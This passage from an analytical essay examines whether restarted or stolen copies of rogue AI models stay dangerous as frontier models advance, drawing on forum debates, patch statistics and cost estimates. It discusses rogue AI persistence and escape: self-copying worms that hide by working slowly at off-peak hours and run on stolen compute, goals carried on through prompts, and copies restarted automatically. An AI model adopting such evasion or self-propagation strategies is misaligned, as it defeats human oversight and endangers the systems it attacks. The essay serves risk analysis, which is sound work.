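So obsolescence easily outweighs cheaper restarting when targets keep up. That conclusion depends mostly on the assumption that they do, and much of the disagreement about rogue AI is over whether that assumption holds.

### The same machine can run a better model

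The simple model counts every restart as new harm. That is often wrong, because someone who can afford to run an old model can usually run a newer, better one on the same hardware. Small recent Qwen models, for example, beat Llama 3.1 405B on Epoch AI's index with less than a tenth of the memory. A criminal who wants a capable assistant has no reason to look for the Llama file. What matters is

*added harm* = *harm with the old copy* − *harm the same person would do without it*.

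For this criminal, the difference is zero or negative. In that case, cheaper hardware makes AI misuse more common in general, but the old file doesn't cause the increase.

This substitution argument is convincing when applied to most people who might restart a public model. It is weaker for a rogue AI, because a newer model may not replace what is specific to the old copy.

A rogue AI's goals are the clearest example of why someone might restart an obsolete model. A copy would pursue whatever aims its training gave it, so someone who sympathises with those aims would want that copy rather than a newer model. If a small program left behind restarts the copy automatically, it runs without anyone choosing it over a newer model.

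Goals may be easier to separate from weights than this suggests. *Personality Self-Replicators*, a forum post, describes agents such as OpenClaw that are defined by a few text files and can use an outside language model for reasoning. Such an agent can spread by copying its text files, without access to any weights. A commenter on another post, *Adaptive Agentic Worms Are Here*, suggests that a model that cared more about spreading a message than about its own weights could put the message into an open model's prompt.

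If a rogue AI could pass its aims on to a newer model, they could survive even after responders had deleted every copy of the old weights. That would strengthen the case that old weights add little risk, but make the clean-up harder. Aims that neither the AI nor anyone else has written down would be difficult to pass on this way.

An old copy might also lack safeguards that newer models have, or contain information that later developers leave out of their training data. For now this is a small advantage, since Hugging Face already hosts thousands of open-model variants with their safety training removed. The advantage would grow if developers found a way to make open models' safeguards hard to remove.

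Finally, the copy may already be on a useful machine. A copy on a university server with enough GPU memory and some saved passwords doesn't have to buy anything, pass an identity check or break in. A newer model would first have to gain access to that server. The price of hardware has little effect on this risk, but responders can reduce it by checking the machines with enough memory to run the copy.

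Substitution therefore mostly reduces the number of restarts that matter. Very few restarts of an ordinary public model do. For a rogue AI, the ones that matter are those by sympathisers, those by people who want to use it as a weapon, and those on machines where it can restart without help from either group.

### Competing with better-funded systems

*Adaptive Agentic Worms Are Here*, a 2026 LessWrong post by the user Derelict, started an argument about how dangerous self-copying agents could be. It was a reaction to the laboratory worm that Guan and colleagues built from a small open-weight model. Derelict argues that someone could easily give such a worm malicious goals, that it might improve its own scaffold as it spread, and that it could avoid notice by working slowly and at off-peak hours.

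Another forum member replied the next day that such agents were very unlikely to threaten humanity's survival. They would have to compete with systems from companies that already use at least 10% of the world's AI computing, buy it more cheaply, and have skilled people improving their models. Even a frontier model that had just escaped would face millions of similar models, many of them doing security work. This member forecast that rogue agents would never hold more than 1% of the computing used to run AI.

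In a related discussion, a commenter used GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, to make the same point. Someone who had GPT-3 in 2011, when the alternatives could barely produce a sentence, could probably have become a millionaire. Anyone who built a business on it today would quickly lose to competitors using current models.

The GPT-3 example is persuasive about an old model's commercial value, because customers compare it with the other models for sale. It is weaker evidence about harm. GPT-3 can still write the same fake reviews it could in 2020, and how much damage they do depends on whether readers and spam filters have changed since then.

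Derelict answered that a worm doesn't have to keep up with frontier models in general, as long as it is good at breaking in, copying itself and staying hidden. The other member replied that how good it must be at these things depends on the defences it faces, and that frontier models will soon set the standard for those defences.

The main dispute is whether cheaper restarting outweighs obsolescence, and both sides could be right about different targets. An old model's attacks would probably become less effective against a company that has newer models test and repair its systems every week, but they could keep working against a hospital with an unpatched server from 2024.

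Derelict's other objection was that a worm steals the computing it uses to search for weaknesses, while defenders have to pay for theirs. Clark (2026) suggests in *Import AI 467* that people may need to release their own agents onto the internet to act like white blood cells against hostile ones, but somebody would have to pay for those agents too.

Stolen hardware also changes the simple model. The cost of chips no longer directly limits the number of restarts, so *N* has to count machines with enough memory and weak enough security, instead of people who can afford to buy or rent them.

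### Guarded hardware

The member who replied to Derelict expects few such machines to exist. Chips that can run frontier models are so valuable that owners won't neglect them. If attackers openly took over a data centre, its owner would probably turn it off, reset everything and start again. An AI that tried to stay hidden could use only a small share of the machines, which would limit what it could do.

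The same member conceded that companies had set up much of their training hardware negligently in early 2026, and blamed this for the July break-in at Hugging Face. The member thought the problem was easy to fix, which may be true, but the incident shows that owning expensive chips doesn't by itself make a company careful.

High rents give owners a reason to take notice, but the hardware an old model needs becomes less valuable over time. Llama 3.1 405B can also run on A100s, which rent for roughly half as much as H100s.

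Falling prices could therefore help an old copy by making hardware easier to afford and owners less likely to notice when someone else is using it. The 2026 price rise should have had the opposite effect. Nobody seems to have measured how closely security follows rental prices, so this is only a plausible guess.

### Whether a restarted model could pay for itself

A copy that earned more than its running cost could rent a server, and then perhaps a second one, without needing a sympathetic owner or a stolen machine.

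*The Agentic Clusterfuck*, a forum post from 2026, describes a future in which people start huge numbers of copies of an open-weight agent because its returns beat those of ordinary investments. Some remove any legal or ethical limits on their copies to earn more. The post gives roughly a 35% chance of something like this happening in the next few years. It estimates that the agent would have to be slightly better than the best closed models available to the public when the post was written, mainly at staying reliable over long tasks.

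A commenter under the post replied that the value of labour is relative. If an open agent can do a job profitably, any established firm can do the same job with its own agents and pay less for chips, storage and electricity, so the lone agent can't charge enough to keep running. The commenter thought crime wouldn't keep it running either, because cartels and intelligence agencies would run better-equipped agents of their own. Neither side had measured earnings to cite.

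The reply is particularly strong for old models. Competition pushes the price of work towards the fixed-capability price, so an old model on rented hardware would break even at best.

Renting eight H100s to run Llama 3.1 405B costs about $22 an hour, so the model would have to earn over $500 a day to cover the rent. A 256 GB Mac Studio is much cheaper. Its $11,299 price comes to about $10 a day over three years, plus electricity. But the Mac generates only six tokens per second, or about 520,000 a day, so it would have to earn at least $20 per million tokens to cover its costs. In September 2026, a busy host could run OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, a newer open model, for between $0.12 and $0.27 per million tokens.

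A restarted copy could get around this if people gave it money, or if it stole some. It could also mine cryptocurrency on hijacked chips, where income depends on the chip, not on the model's ability. Otherwise, the chance to be self-supporting doesn't last long, and a model that could have covered its costs when it was stored may be unable to by the time it is restarted.

### How quickly defences improve

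The argument that frontier models will make old ones less effective depends on people fixing the software flaws that frontier models find. Anthropic has been looking for such flaws since April 2026 through Project Glasswing, which gives selected companies and open-source developers access to its powerful Mythos models. Anthropic also searches open-source software itself and reports what it finds to the people who maintain each program.

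Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) gives the figures critics quote most. On 2 November, Anthropic's public ledger listed 217 flaws as fixed and another 4,866 as with maintainers. At first sight, people had fixed about 4% of the flaws they knew about.

The dashboard that Anthropic (2026) publishes alongside the ledger gives a fuller picture:

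| Stage, as of 2 November 2026 | Findings |
| --- | --- |
| Possible flaws that the models found | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers after review | 1,862 |
| Reported to maintainers directly | 3,225 |
| Patched by maintainers | 629 |

Cornelißen (2026) explains in *Glasswing*, a German comparison of the two sets of numbers, that the 217 are only the flaws marked "fixed" in the ledger. They are part of the 629 for which maintainers have released a patch. By that count, maintainers had fixed about one in eight of the flaws reported to them.

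Even this may make maintainers look slower than they are, because some reports are wrong. Anthropic warns that the 3,225 reports it sent directly may include false positives. According to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had rejected 19 of 34 published reports, confirmed six as minor flaws, and not yet assessed the other nine.

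Many reports are also recent. The ledger grew from 2,736 entries on 8 September to 7,349 on 2 November. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) says that removing duplicates and withdrawn findings lowered the total number of reports between October and November. Still, the number marked as fixed rose by only 15 in those two months.

VulnCheck sells data about security flaws, so it has a commercial interest in the subject. It found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 officially catalogued flaws it could trace to Anthropic. An old model may therefore not be able to use a flaw even if it remains unfixed.

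Better reports seem to help. Cornelißen runs a much smaller AI search for flaws, in which every finding is checked and reproducibly demonstrated before it goes to the maintainers. Maintainers have fixed 80% of its 120 findings. The ledger also understates how fast large companies are moving, because it omits flaws that Glasswing's partners fix in their own products. Anthropic's *Glasswing initial update* reports that one release from the security company Palo Alto Networks had over five times as many patches as usual, and that Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before.

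A patch protects only those who install it, and the evidence on installation is worse. Verizon's yearly study of data breaches, described in Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026), found that about 13,000 organisations had completely fixed only 26% of the flaws on the US government's list of those that attackers are known to use, down from 38% a year earlier. The median time for a full fix rose from 32 to 43 days. The data predate the surge in AI-discovered flaws, so they can't show how organisations have coped with it. A later study by the credit rating company Moody's, described in Poireault's *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds* (2026), gives a median of 87 days.

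One security worker in the 2026 debate estimated that at least two in three companies couldn't hold off a moderately skilled attacker for more than a few weeks. The worker's customers tend to call just after being hacked, which could skew the estimate. The worker tried to allow for this, but the figure is still one person's impression.

The critics are therefore right that many targets change slowly. This matters for the simple model, because harm that doesn't fall eventually dominates harm that does. Suppose 90% of an old model's harm comes from attacking well-maintained systems and shrinks tenfold each year, while 10% comes from systems that nobody updates. If the cost of restarting halves each year and *e* is 1, the total changes as follows:

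| | Start | 1 year | 2 years | 3 years | 4 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Total harm | 1.00 | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.81 | 1.60 |

Obsolescence outweighs cheaper restarting at first, so the total falls, but it returns to its starting level after a little over three years. In reality, the growth would stop at some point, because the pool of interested people is limited and even neglected systems eventually get replaced. Other attackers would also be using newer models against the same systems, so an old copy might add little to the damage. But an old model that looks harmless a year after a clean-up may not remain so.

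Newer models can even help an old one by finding software flaws. When a maintainer publishes a fix, the description shows where the flaw was. An old model that can search the web can read the description and may then be able to attack anyone who hasn't installed the patch, using a flaw it could never have found itself.

### If frontier progress stops

All of this assumes that frontier models keep getting better. If governments or companies paused AI development, old models would stop falling behind, while the cost of running them could keep dropping.

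If cost and harm per restart both halve every year, total harm stays level. During a three-year pause, *d* would fall to zero and total harm would rise eightfold. If costs fell by 25% a year instead, it would rise by a factor of 2.4. These are upper limits, because defenders could use the pause to work through the backlog of known flaws with existing models, and organisations could catch up on patches.

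The effect on hardware prices depends on the kind of pause. A ban on large training runs would leave many chips without work. Their owners would probably rent them out for other purposes, and restarting an old model would get cheaper. Limits on making or selling chips would make restarting more expensive, at least for people who didn't already own chips.

A pause in deployment would be worse for defenders than a pause in training. If companies had to withdraw their newest models, legitimate users would lose them, but whoever restarted an illegal copy would ignore the rule. The gap in capability between old copies and the models used to defend against them would then shrink. The forum member who expected little danger from rogue agents made an exception for this case, and thought agents might even take over the economy if nobody could use frontier models against them. The evidence on old models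 comes nowhere near supporting that prediction, but the concern is a good reason to exempt defensive work from such a ban.

A pause matters most for a stolen copy that was at the frontier when the pause began. Open-weight models normally catch up with such a copy within months. If the pause also covered open-weight models, the copy could stay ahead of everything available to the public until the pause ended.

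In a 2024 discussion of self-copying AI, one participant guessed that having powerful AIs at large might make a serious slowdown 20% less likely to work. Another replied that a world able to pause AI development could easily restrict rogue agents too. That seems too optimistic. Monitoring large training sites would make it hard for a rogue AI to train a much better successor, but it would miss a copy of the existing model running on a single server.
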